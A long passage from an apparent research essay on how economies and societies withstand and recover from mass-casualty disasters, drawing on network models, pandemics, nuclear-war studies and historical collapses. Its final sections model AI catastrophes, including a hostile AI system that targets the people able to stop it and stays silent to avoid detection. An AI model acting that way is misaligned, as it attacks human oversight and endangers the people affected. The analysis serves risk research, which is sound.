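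In the most extreme case in the national network, two firms caused a combined loss of 0.36 per cent of output when they failed separately, but 94 per cent when they failed together. Such pairs are very rare. Out of two million random pairs, only 0.14 per cent did more than four times the expected damage, and most of those did little damage in total. On average, pairs did only 0.71 per cent more damage when they failed together than when they failed separately.

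But a disaster that closed 1,000 firms at random would include almost 500,000 pairs, and at that rate about 700 of them would be of the more than fourfold kind. Fialkowski and colleagues also found sets of three and four firms that could together bring down nearly the whole network, although none of the firms could affect more than a tenth of it alone. The model leaves out much of what managers would do in response, such as redesigning a product or reopening a closed plant, so it probably exaggerates these collapses.

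### How well did models predict the losses from COVID-19?

The pandemic let economists test such models against a real shock. In May 2020 a team at Oxford predicted that Britain's second-quarter output would be 21.5 per cent below its level at the end of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1 per cent. The median forecast from other institutions was 16.6 per cent, and the Bank of England expected 30 per cent.

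*In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) later examined why the team's forecast had done so well. Many earlier models assumed that industries needed inputs in fixed proportions, so losing half of any input halved production. Steelmakers buy restaurant meals for their staff and clients, so in such a model closing the restaurants stops the steelworks. Other models let firms swap inputs too freely, so a steelworks could replace iron with energy. Pichler and colleagues instead asked industry analysts whether each of 55 industries could keep producing for two months without a given input. In their model, firms can draw on their stocks, and production stops only when a critical input runs out.

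The simulated economy collapsed almost completely under severe shocks and fixed recipes, but under mild shocks and free substitution it shrank much less than Britain's did. Several combinations in between gave roughly the right total decline, so matching the total doesn't prove that the model had the mechanism right. The original forecasts for individual industries were off by 14 percentage points on average, and the model did badly on car-making and air travel.

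Cold War researchers had faced the same problem. *Studies of Postdisaster Economic Recovery* (Hill, 1987) describes Wright and Smith's 1965 model of the American economy after a nuclear attack. In the model, the same attack stopped the economy entirely if factories needed all their usual inputs, but left nearly all the surviving capacity usable if they could do without some of them.

The British forecast is also a limited test of what happens when workers are lost, because most of the fall in output in 2020 came from lockdowns and customers staying away. Relatively few workers had died, and the government let many essential businesses stay open.

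### What happened to essential work in 1918 and from 2020 to 2022?

In the autumn of 1918, influenza kept many Americans away from essential jobs for a few weeks. Thomas Garrett's *Economic Effects of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2007) collects newspaper reports from the time. On one day in October, 124 of about 400 transport workers at the Memphis streetcar company were ill, and the local telephone company lacked more than a hundred operators. Coal companies in Tennessee and Kentucky reported that production had halved. Newspapers probably wrote most about the worst-hit places. François Velde found in *What Happened to the US Economy During the 1918 Influenza Pandemic?* (2022) that national industrial output fell sharply but rebounded within months, with no sign of extra business failures. The epidemic killed less than 1 per cent of Americans, so most of the absent workers came back.

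COVID-19 caused similar, mostly temporary, gaps. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) gathers figures from several industries. American meat processing fell by 40 per cent at its worst, because people worked close together in the plants. Farm production fell by only 2.6 per cent in 2020. A third of American water utilities had staff shortages that affected their operations, and 40 per cent had trouble hiring. Most data centres struggled to keep enough operators and technicians, but many had already struggled before the pandemic.

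The Omicron variant caused another wave of absences. In early January 2022, a US Census Bureau survey found that about 8.8 million people, equivalent to 5 to 6 per cent of everyone in work, were not working because they had COVID-19 symptoms or were caring for someone who did. Airlines cancelled flights and some schools closed for lack of staff, but there was no general failure of power, water or food supplies.

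Fear can keep people from work even when few have died. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed roughly 0.1 per cent of Liberia's population, but national rice yields fell by 12 per cent, and by up to 25 per cent in the worst-affected districts. Mulhall and colleagues attribute the fall largely to fear of infection. A disease as deadly as Ebola and as contagious as measles could keep far more people at home.

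Absences can empty a workplace faster than deaths, but the gap is usually shorter. For example, a power-grid control room might have five crews and isolate a whole crew for two weeks if one member is infected. If a new crew has to isolate every three days, starting on day 1, all five are away by day 13, and the room is empty for two days until the first crew returns on day 15. Managers might cover those two days by bringing in retired operators or letting healthy staff return early.

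Deaths cause a milder but much longer shortage in this example. A desk staffed day and night takes 168 hours of work a week, or about 34 hours for each of five operators. If two of them die, the other three must each work 56 hours a week until replacements qualify, which may take a year or more. Exhausted operators also make more mistakes. A severe epidemic would cause a few weeks of mass absence followed by years of overwork.

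### How long would stocks have to last?

If output falls below what people need, they can live on stored supplies while they rebuild. Winter's *Economic Viability After Thermonuclear War* (1963), a RAND Corporation study, described recovery from a nuclear attack as a race between restoring production and running out of essential supplies. Winter studied what the surviving resources would make possible and did not predict what would happen. His RAND colleague Jack Hirshleifer, however, argued in *Economic Recovery* (1965) that history gave no reason for pessimism about eventual recovery.

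In Winter's model, as Hill reproduces it, an economy can just sustain itself when

L × f(K/L) = cL + dK + R.

L is the number of workers, K is the amount of equipment and buildings, and f(K/L) is what each worker produces, which rises with the amount of equipment per worker. The right-hand side is what the economy must produce: c for each worker to live on, dK to replace what wears out, and R for fixed commitments such as defence. An economy with too little equipment to produce this much will run down unless it has stocks to live on while it builds more.

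If output restarts at 40 per cent of need, people must draw 60 per cent of the first month's supplies from stocks. The total they draw from stocks depends on how quickly output rises.

| Month | Output if it rises 10 points a month | Months of stock used so far | Output if it rises 5 points a month | Months of stock used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 60% | 1.5 | 50% | 1.65 |
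| 6 | 90% | 2.1 | 65% | 2.85 |
| 7 | 100% | 2.1 | 70% | 3.15 |
| 12 | 100% | 2.1 | 95% | 3.9 |

A country with three months of stocks can cover the shortfall if output rises by 10 percentage points a month. If output rises by only 5 points a month, stocks run out in the seventh month, when output is still 70 per cent of need. If output restarts at only 20 per cent of need, three months of stocks are not enough even with a rise of 10 points a month, because the shortfall uses 3.6 months of stock.

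Running out of stored goods can also reduce output. *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned that consumption would then fall to the level of current production. Hungry and poorly equipped workers would produce less, so consumption would fall again. According to the report, the United States might have returned to the economic equivalent of the Middle Ages by the time this spiral stopped. This was a judgement about a very large nuclear attack, and the report did not calculate how far the spiral would go.

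A disaster that kills people without destroying property helps the survivors by leaving them more supplies and equipment per person. If half the population dies, a two-month stock of food lasts four months. In Winter's model, output per worker also rises because each worker has more equipment, much as real wages rose in England after the Black Death. But the model treats all workers as interchangeable, so it can't represent a country that has plenty of labour and machinery but has lost the few people who run its refineries.

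### What if electricity and industry failed everywhere?

Farms would still grow food without electricity or industry, but much less of it. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2024) estimates yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat after a worldwide loss of electrical services, which could follow a solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a cyberattack or a pandemic. It uses a statistical model of how yields vary with climate, soil, fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery.

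In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining fertiliser, pesticides and fuel, yields fell by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. Once those stocks were gone, the drop was 35 to 48 per cent. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75 per cent. Most African countries would lose less, because their farmers use fewer industrial inputs. Unlike in the example of the race, output falls further over time, because the stocks keep production going as well as feeding people.

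The estimates assume that industry fails everywhere and that nobody restores it or finds substitutes on a large scale. They also leave out shortages of farm workers. The model was fitted to differences between farms in a working world economy, so it may be less reliable for conditions far from those.

Hunger would also depend on how many people had died. If harvests fell by 40 per cent and nobody died, food per person would fall by 40 per cent. If half the population had died, that reduced harvest would give each survivor 20 per cent more food than before, provided enough workers remained to bring it in.

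The food would still have to reach people. Mulhall and colleagues point out that most regions depend on distant farms and on specialised transport workers who are hard to replace. Estimates of how fast deliveries would fail are much rougher than those for crops. The American Trucking Associations, an industry lobby group, has warned that shops would start to run short of food about three days after lorries stopped. Britain's experience in September 2000, when protesters blockaded fuel depots and refineries, gives some support for such short times. Within about a week, most filling stations had run dry and some supermarkets were rationing food. Deliveries recovered quickly when the blockade ended because the drivers, fuel and refineries were still there.

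### Which systems would need people soonest?

Mulhall and colleagues estimate that the United States would need about 27 million vital workers on site during the first three months of an extreme pandemic, with a plausible range of 14 to 48 million. The range is wide because it depends on judgements about which jobs can wait. Officials classed about 55 million workers as essential during COVID-19, so perhaps half of those jobs could pause for a time. There would be far too few suitable protective masks for 27 million people.

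The systems people depend on most differ in how long they can run unattended. The times below are rough estimates, since no study has tested all five under the same conditions.

| System | Work that needs people on site | When trouble starts without them | What gives more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Control rooms, power stations, line repairs | Hours in control rooms, days to weeks for repairs | Automatic controls, lower demand |
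| Water | Treatment, pumping, pipe repairs | One to several days | Storage tanks, boiling water at home |
| Fuel | Refineries, pipelines, tanker driving | Hours at refineries, days at filling stations | Storage tanks, rationing |
| Food transport | Driving, warehouses, food processing | Days for fresh food in cities | Food at home, grain stores |
| Medicines | Factories, quality testing, pharmacies | Days to weeks in hospitals, one to three months for many patients at home | Stocks, alternative drugs |

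Electricity is the most exposed system, because it needs skilled people at all hours and the other four depend on it. A few absences matter more in a control room than on a farm. Nuclear power stations can run for 18 to 24 months between refuellings, but each refuelling requires hundreds of specialists working close together. This would be a particular problem for France, because it gets about 65 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power.

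Water and medicines would take longer to run short, but they have fewer substitutes. People can boil dirty water if they have fuel, but they can't make insulin at home. *The Effects of Nuclear War* said medicines would probably be the only essential goods in desperately short supply at first, because many expire quickly and the attack would have destroyed the cities where the factories were. An epidemic would leave the factories standing, so the shortage would start later and depend more on whether trained staff and imported ingredients were available.

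Backup generators work only until their fuel runs out. Refuelling them requires a tanker driver, a depot with fuel and a working pump to load the tanker, and data centre operators without priority contracts may not get fuel at all. The pump may itself need electricity, so power and fuel supplies can depend on each other. Two-way dependence of this kind causes sudden collapse in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, though in practice someone could still siphon fuel from parked lorries or pump it by hand.

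Automated systems need fewer people to run them, but it is harder to improvise repairs. Hill reports that researchers were already worried in 1975 about industry's move from air-pressure controls to electronic ones, whose components came from a few vulnerable factories. A highly automated waterworks might run for days with nobody there, but if its control system then failed, a surviving plumber might not be able to restart it.

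## How far can past recoveries be extrapolated to a worldwide catastrophe?

In the early 1960s the US Air Force wanted to know what might follow a nuclear war. No full-scale nuclear war had happened, so Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, studied how societies had coped with earlier disasters. The Fraser Institute's *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* quotes his 1963 conclusion that history suggested "an extraordinary resiliency of human populations and social structures". He accepted that nobody could prove a disaster would never break a society, but he found no historical support for the popular picture of survivors turning into savages. People who estimate the odds of recovery from a worldwide catastrophe still make much the same argument from past disasters.

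### What did the nuclear-war planners conclude?

Hamburg was one of Hirshleifer's best examples of recovery. Allied fire-bombing in the summer of 1943 destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 per cent of those at risk. Electricity and gas were adequate again within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and within a few months the city had regained 80 per cent of its former productivity. But about half of the survivors had left, and 500,000 people resettled permanently in other parts of Germany. Hirshleifer's later encyclopedia article, *Disaster and Recovery*, distinguishes disasters like this, in which the rest of a society can help, from famines, revolutions and total wars that threaten the whole social order.

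His examples of society-wide disasters had more to do with policy than with deaths. Between 1917 and 1921 the Bolsheviks suppressed private trade in Russia and requisitioned food. Moscow and Petrograd lost more than half of their people, and by 1920 industrial output was 20 per cent of its 1913 level. The government legalised private trade in 1921, and by 1923 industrial output was 75 per cent above its 1920 level but still only about 36 per cent of its 1913 level. The Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this recovery a boom.

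In post-war Germany, price controls and a glut of nearly worthless money had emptied the shops, and city people travelled to the countryside to barter their belongings for food. A currency reform in June 1948 cut the money supply by 93 per cent, and officials lifted most price controls. Goods reappeared almost overnight, and short-distance rail travel fell to less than 40 per cent of its previous volume as the foraging trips stopped. American aid was also arriving in 1948, so the reform was not the only cause of the growth that followed. Both cases suggest that an economy can stall while it still has workers and factories, and revive when a government restores money and trade, though each country had a government strong enough to do that.

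The Black Death was a closer match for mass mortality. In his 1966 study of the plague, Hirshleifer found that Western Europe recovered within a decade, without fundamental disruption of its economic or political systems. Economic progress then slowed or reversed for a century, perhaps because of war, a changing climate and further plague. He warned that the plague could hardly support direct inferences about nuclear war, but concluded that collapse was not "a necessary consequence of massive disaster". That conclusion is modest, because a single society that came through a massive disaster is enough to prove it, even if nine out of ten others collapsed.

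The Office of Technology Assessment was more worried about what survivors could organise. *The Effects of Nuclear War* judged in 1979 that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, and that enough equipment would probably survive. But people might refuse to go to work for fear that looters would empty their homes, and a weakened government might struggle to provide a currency that workers would trust as pay. Owners would hide their stocks of goods from officials to avoid confiscation. With so many owners dead, it might be unclear who was entitled to repair or sell a factory.

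Hirshleifer agreed with much of this. He thought recovery from a society-wide disaster would depend on whether a government could maintain or restore property rights and markets. In an early article, *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, he had warned that the social and political effects of heavy bombing might outweigh the material ones. This left open whether a capable government would still exist. Siena's council kept working through the Black Death. Egypt's rulers also stayed in power, but they used that power to exploit the surviving peasants.

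### The modern case for optimism

The most detailed recent argument that humanity could survive a collapse is Luisa Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* (2020), research funded by the Forethought Foundation. Rodriguez considered three worldwide disasters and counted civilisation as collapsed only if nearly all the world's systems for food, water, power, transport, communication and government failed together for more than six months.

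| Disaster | Initial survivors | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all people die, with buildings and climate unharmed | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90 per cent die, with widespread destruction and a severely colder climate | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| 99.99 per cent die, with similar damage | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors could live on leftover goods for one to ten years while they learned to feed themselves. One to two billion people are probably already subsistence farmers, and Rodriguez expects at least a tenth of them to manage without modern inputs.

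In the mildest case, she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. Some experts disagree, and one told her that some specialists expect the economy to fail if 40 per cent of people have died or stopped working, though she could find no written source for that threshold. If civilisation did collapse everywhere, she expects the number of survivors to fall from four billion to between 10 and 100 million, largely through starvation and fighting over supplies. She is therefore optimistic that humanity would avoid extinction, even if more than 97 per cent of the initial survivors died.

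Part of her argument is arithmetical. If N groups of survivors each have an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is q^N. With 800 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it rises to 45 per cent, but she thinks each group that large would have much more than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

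Rodriguez acknowledges that the calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a common threat, such as a lasting change in the climate, would kill every group, the chance of extinction is at least 10 per cent, however many groups there are.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues from history in his chapter on collapse in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). According to a summary of the chapter by the video channel A Happier World, the Black Death killed about a tenth of humanity but did little to hold back Europe's technology and economy. The summary also describes Hiroshima's recovery from the atomic bomb of 1945, which killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90 per cent of the buildings. Within days a bank reopened, water pumps worked and some trains ran, and within a decade the population was back to its former level.

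MacAskill says in the book's notes that he chose examples of "strikingly speedy recovery". Some services that returned within days had been outside the blast area. The bank paid out money on trust because most of its records had burned. Parts of the city were still in ruins years later.

Hiroshima's population also could not have recovered so fast through births alone. Estimates of its size before the bombing range from 255,000 to 343,000, so if 140,000 residents died, at most about 203,000 were left. By 1955 the city had 357,000 people. That is growth of at least 5.8 per cent a year, whereas the world's population has never grown much faster than 2 per cent. Most of the increase must have come from people returning or moving in, which makes Hiroshima good evidence of how quickly an otherwise functioning country can repopulate a ruined city.

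MacAskill also considers a disaster that kills 99 per cent of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, with far more knowledge and equipment. But he reports an objection from Matthew van der Merwe. A six-year-old can be healthy at 20 kilograms, but an adult who shrank to that weight would die. Similarly, a society that depends on billions of people may fail if it suddenly falls to 80 million, even though one that grew up with that number may work well.

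### Why might a modern collapse be worse?

Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse, thinks many ancient collapses were milder than their reputation suggests. In an essay for the magazine Aeon, he notes that the Maya decline took three centuries, and that some cities flourished while others emptied. An Egyptian governor named Ankhtifi described people so hungry that they ate their children. But he claimed to have managed the crisis, so he had reason to make it sound terrible. Ordinary people's tombs became richer and more common in the same period. When the Sumerian state fell in Mesopotamia, peasants may have escaped heavy taxes, forced labour and crowded, diseased cities.

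The evidence for these benefits is patchy, because people who starved or fled may have left no tomb. Still, it is a good reason not to measure a collapse by what happened to palaces and kings, because elites produced most of the written records and had the most to lose.

Kemp nevertheless expects a modern collapse to be worse, for four reasons. People depend more on services that states and large networks provide. Few people know how to live off the land or make everyday goods. Modern weapons could make a political breakdown much deadlier. The Soviet Union, for example, had 39,000 nuclear weapons when it fell. Finally, failures can spread because the world is so interconnected.

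Kemp's example of dependence on services is New York's blackout of July 1977, when police arrested 4,500 looters. Losing electricity a century earlier would hardly have mattered. But Hirshleifer points out that people in the same city mostly cooperated during the blackout of 1965, so losing power doesn't cause disorder by itself, and Kemp also mentions the city's financial troubles in the 1970s. His argument about interconnection draws on Buldyrev and colleagues' network model, which leaves out repairs. His point about the loss of practical skills is harder to dismiss, since most people in a medieval kingdom could grow food.

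Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery for the book *How Worlds Collapse*, is less pessimistic about rebuilding. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He is more concerned that the political and ethical systems dominating the recovered world might be much worse than today's.

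A recovered world might also collapse again. In a note to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives an example. Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that the chance of collapse in a century is 1 per cent, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 40 per cent. Their overall estimate of the chance of collapse is 4.9 per cent. If civilisation then does collapse, the probability of the gloomier view rises from 10 to 82 per cent, and the chance of another collapse after recovery is about 33 per cent. MacAskill adds that more realistic starting beliefs would shift less, but a first collapse should still make people more worried about a second.

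### What can the historical cases prove?

Even if every society studied had recovered from mass death, the risk of collapse could still be substantial. Suppose historians had 20 independent cases of mass death, and no society had collapsed in any of them. If the true chance of collapse were p, the chance of seeing no collapses would be (1 − p)^20. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so 20 recoveries could not rule out a risk of about one in seven at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 cases without a collapse.

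The real cases are not independent. Siena, Perpignan and Venice suffered the same plague, traded across the same sea and had similar laws, so their recoveries are partly one piece of evidence counted three times. If 20 cases provided only as much evidence as five independent ones, the upper limit would rise from 14 to 45 per cent.

The recorded cases are not a random sample either, because societies that vanished left fewer records. For example, if 20 of 100 societies collapsed after mass death, and records survive from half of the 80 that recovered but only a tenth of those that collapsed, historians can study 40 recoveries and two collapses. Collapse would seem to follow about 5 per cent of disasters, when the true figure is 20 per cent. A historian who picked 20 of these 42 cases at random would have a 27 per cent chance of finding no collapses.

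Some biases work in the other direction. Hirshleifer, quoted on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, observed that chroniclers tend to record "the extreme and unusual as opposed to the typical". Researchers who look for collapses are also more likely to write about Rome or the Maya than about towns that carried on. Nobody knows how far the opposing biases cancel out.

Some past societies failed to recover from disaster. Hirshleifer wrote that recovery was "by no means universal", and gave ancient Crete, the Maya and the centuries after the fall of Rome as examples, though it is uncertain whether mass death caused any of them. Alfani and Murphy, in *Plague and Lethal Epidemics in the Preindustrial World*, note that apparently similar epidemics had very different consequences. Even a good estimate of the average risk might therefore be little help in predicting the effects of the next disaster.

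A worldwide catastrophe would also lie outside the range of past experience. A Happier World says that no past collapse killed more than 20 per cent of the world's population. Most of the societies that recovered could trade with less damaged places, take in migrants from them or receive aid. Today's one to two billion subsistence farmers are at most about a quarter of humanity, whereas in most earlier societies the majority of people worked on the land. More cases from the fourteenth century would make estimates for medieval cities more precise, but they could not show what would happen to a mostly urban world with no outside help.

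### How long might recovery take?

*Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic worldwide comparison of recoveries in the distant past. It uses more than 40,000 radiocarbon dates from sites between the Arctic and the tropics. Larger populations leave more remains to date, so a drop in the number of dates from a period suggests that the population had fallen. According to Bournemouth University, where Riris works, the median downturn lasted 98 years, and many lasted centuries.

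Populations that suffered downturns more often were better at withstanding and recovering from them. Riris suggests that people learned from each disaster, or that those whose customs happened to suit a crisis survived and passed those customs on. The link might also be partly arithmetical, since a region whose downturns each last 400 years has time for only a few of them.

The dates are little evidence about courts, trade or living standards, and a region may have refilled with migrants from its neighbours. But they are a useful check on claims that societies recover within a few years. They are only weak evidence that the modern world's lack of experience with deep falls in population would slow its recovery, since modern countries can also learn from other people's disasters.

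It is much harder to estimate whether survivors would rebuild industry. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considers survivors who have lost both industry and farming. People invented farming independently in several regions after the climate stabilised about 11,700 years ago, so she thinks it would return quickly wherever the climate allowed. An industrial revolution has happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, so we can't tell from history whether it was likely or a fluke.

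Historians disagree about how readily agricultural societies industrialise. Some think ancient Rome or Song dynasty China, which had blast furnaces and water-powered textile machines, came close. Others think industrialisation in Britain depended on a rare mix of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. By 1500 the peoples of the Americas had farmed for thousands of years but were nowhere near industrialising, as MacAskill acknowledges in his notes.

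Rodriguez guesses that a farming society starting from scratch would need 10,000 years on average to industrialise, with a 90 per cent range of 500 to 30,000 years. If she assumes more pessimistically that Britain's early success had only a one-in-ten chance of happening, the average rises to 90,000 years. She then estimates that surviving books, tools and machines would make progress 3 to 90 times faster, cutting the time to 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic one.

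Rodriguez puts the odds of eventual recovery at between 97 and 99.99 per cent. The odds are this high largely because she assumes that only a natural hazard capable of wiping out humanity, with a chance of about 1 in 870,000 each year, could prevent recovery. Her calculation leaves out the possibility that survivors would stay farmers indefinitely. She published the draft with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong, and she had become somewhat less optimistic, mainly because extreme climate change might make farming harder for a very long time.

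Modern examples of rapid industrialisation don't help much. In China, farming's share of the workforce fell from about 80 to 25 per cent in roughly 50 years, but China could buy machines and learn methods from countries that already had them.

Estimates of recovery time vary so widely partly because they measure the return of different things.

| Source | What has to return | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
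| Hirshleifer | Western Europe's economy after the Black Death | About a decade, then a long slowdown |
| Riris and colleagues | A region's population | Median of 98 years |
| *Pandemics and cities* | A European city's population before the plague | Two centuries on average |
| Rodriguez, best case | Industrial technology worldwide | 100 to 3,700 years |
| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | Industrial technology worldwide | 1,000 to 33,000 years |

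### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Researchers can partly test whether survivors could learn essential skills from books. Rodriguez searched a popular survival handbook for the facts that might have saved several doomed European expeditions, and found nearly all of them or close substitutes. But following an instruction is much harder than finding it, as it was for the physicists who failed to build lasers from published designs. Researchers could give volunteers a handbook, some seed and a plot of land, and see how many could feed themselves after a year.

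Surveys and engineering trials could also narrow the dispute over raw materials. A Happier World warns that 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without easily mined coal, and that such coal is running out. Rodriguez and the researcher Carl Shulman have suggested that later societies might have an easier time, because they could salvage what earlier people had mined and refined. Arepo replies that much of the refined metal would corrode within perhaps 500 years, so salvage would help only if people rebuilt soon enough. The dispute depends on corrosion, accessible deposits and how long people would take to rebuild, and researchers can measure the first two now.

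It is harder to find out whether survivors would cooperate. Sociologists find that people usually help one another after earthquakes and floods, but in most of those disasters people could expect outside help. Rodriguez thinks survivors of a worldwide collapse would fight over supplies because they could not expect any. Sieges and famines in which no outside help came would be better evidence than ordinary disasters, though they were still local.

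Other disagreements are about what counts as recovery, and no excavation or experiment can settle them. Suppose that three centuries after a catastrophe, a billion people live in healthy, peaceful farming villages with no large states and no industry. By Rodriguez's test, they have not recovered. Kemp might say that many of them live better than the subjects of ancient empires did, and Belfield would ask who makes the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that recovery need not recreate present institutions, and that a society could rebuild and still permanently lose something else, such as control over its own future.

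Some estimates that seem to conflict measure different things. Rodriguez puts the chance that humanity would regain its technology at 97 per cent or more, while Arepo, in one example, gives a rebuilt civilisation only a 15 per cent chance of reaching other stars without another collapse. Both could be right, because Arepo's figure covers only what happens after technology returns.

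## Which AI catastrophes resemble the historical cases, and which do not?

An AI catastrophe could resemble a plague, a long power cut or a conquest, so no single historical comparison covers every case. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or deliberate damage to the climate. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers concluded AI was unlikely to do this on its own. It could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions.

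RAND asked about extinction, but a disaster that left billions of people alive could still wreck governments and hospitals. History's usefulness as a guide to such a disaster depends on what the disaster destroys, who dies and whether anyone is left to help.

| Scenario | What is destroyed | Who dies | Outside help | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic made with AI's help | Lives, but little property | People of all kinds, perhaps more health workers | From places that keep the disease out | Black Death |
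| AI-aided attacks on infrastructure | Equipment, data and services | Mainly people who depend on medical care, at first | Likely, unless the attacks are worldwide | Puerto Rico after the 2017 hurricane |
| Loss of control to a hostile system | Whatever the system attacks | Possibly the people best able to stop it | From places beyond its reach, if any | Central Mexico after 1520 |
| Emergency shutdown of networks or power | Services, but little equipment | Patients first, then people without food or water | Little, if the shutdown is worldwide | None on this scale |

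### A pandemic made with AI's help

Michael Vermeer, the RAND study's lead author, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war were more tangible concerns than AI doom. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND rated pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. But people could use AI to help create a pandemic, and once the disease was spreading, its origin would make little difference to the survivors' courts and hospitals.

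This scenario is the closest to the historical cases. Like the Black Death, it would leave the survivors with more buildings, tools and stored food per person. If nearly everyone fell ill at once, Western Samoa in 1918, where too few people were well enough to nurse the rest, would be a better guide to the first weeks.

Health workers might die at a higher rate than the population as a whole. Evans, Goldstein and Popova (2015), in *Health-care worker mortality and the legacy of the Ebola epidemic*, estimated that Ebola had killed about 8 per cent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives but only 0.1 per cent of its population. The ratio could not be that high if a disease killed a large share of the population. But if a pandemic killed 10 per cent of the population and 30 per cent of health workers, there would still be 22 per cent fewer health workers per head.

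An engineered pandemic would differ from the Black Death mainly in how far it might reach. Siena could hire a magistrate from another city, and migrants refilled Barcelona within about five years. A disease that spread everywhere would leave no such outside supply of people, except in places that managed to keep it out, as American Samoa kept out the 1918 flu. Whoever made the disease might also make another. In Egypt, even natural repeated outbreaks slowed recovery.

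### Attacks on power, water and records

An attack on infrastructure could kill few people at first and leave nearly all officials and engineers alive. Hurricane Maria, which destroyed most of Puerto Rico's power grid in September 2017, is a closer comparison than Haiti's earthquake, which brought buildings down on the people inside them.

*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) surveyed 3,299 households. The average household went 84 days without electricity and 68 without water before the end of the year. The survey implied about 4,645 extra deaths, with a range of 793 to 8,498, and relatives attributed about a third of the deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. The central estimate is only about 0.14 per cent of the island's population. But the mainland United States sent repair crews, fuel and generators. A country under attack might get less help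 if its neighbours had lost power too.

AI systems might also cause this kind of damage without anyone intending it. Gruetzemacher describes "accidental" loss of control, in which many systems, interacting too fast for people to intervene, use up something essential, such as energy or the money that keeps financial markets working. These failures should end when someone cuts the connections between the systems. The survivors would then have a fixed amount of damage to repair, much as they would after a storm.

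### Why would a continuing adversary change the comparison?

A plague or an earthquake does not respond to what survivors do, but a hostile AI system might undo their repairs. Suppose crews repair a share r of the broken equipment each month, while the system breaks a share b of the working equipment. The share that works, W, changes each month by

ΔW = r(1 − W) − bW.

It settles where repairs and new damage balance, at W = r ÷ (r + b). The table shows how much equipment eventually works at two repair speeds.

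| New damage each month | Crews repair 20% a month | Crews repair 10% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 5% of working equipment | 80% | 67% |
| 20% of working equipment | 50% | 33% |

Losing half the repair crews only delays full recovery if there is no new damage, but if the damage continues, the loss lowers the maximum level of recovery that survivors can reach. The model treats the rates of damage and repair as constant. In practice, people might learn to protect their equipment, or the AI system might attack the crews.

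Ukraine has had to repair its power grid while under attack by a human enemy. The International Energy Agency reported in *Ukraine's Energy Security and the Coming Winter* (2024) that Russia had destroyed, damaged or occupied roughly two-thirds of the country's pre-war generating capacity. There were long blackouts, but engineers kept the grid running with donated equipment and electricity from the European Union. This suggests that a society can function for years under continuing attack, though perhaps not without allies the enemy cannot reach.

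An adversary can also choose whom to kill, as the Khmer Rouge did. Cambodia could start rebuilding its professions only after Vietnam's army drove the regime out. A hostile AI system might likewise target the people best able to stop it, so the survivors' institutions could lose far more capacity than one would expect from the death toll.

But a system might have reasons to keep some institutions working. In central Mexico, the Spaniards preserved many local governments to collect tribute and draft labour. If a hostile system needed people to run power stations, it might protect those stations and their staff. The society would then have recovered by a narrow measure such as electricity production, even though its people had lost control of it.

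Survivors might also not know when the danger had passed. Burial counts show when a plague is fading, and aftershocks usually become weaker. A quiet month after the apparent defeat of an AI system is harder to interpret. For example, suppose survivors think there is a 50 per cent chance that the system is still active, and that an active system would give itself away in one month out of ten. After n quiet months, the chance that it is still active is

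0.9^n ÷ (1 + 0.9^n).

The probability that the system survives falls from 50 per cent to 42 per cent after three months of silence, 22 per cent after a year and 7 per cent after two years. If the system could stay silent indefinitely, its silence would not be evidence that it was gone, and the probability would stay at 50 per cent. Investors and builders would then have good reason to hold back for years, even if the system was gone.

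The danger from an AI system may never end by itself. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. A comment there argues that once people had lost control, a system would not need to act quickly, because it could have billions of years to carry out a plan. That would be true only if nobody could ever regain control, but the possibility is a reason to doubt recovery estimates that count only the deaths in the first few months.

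### What harm would an emergency shutdown do?

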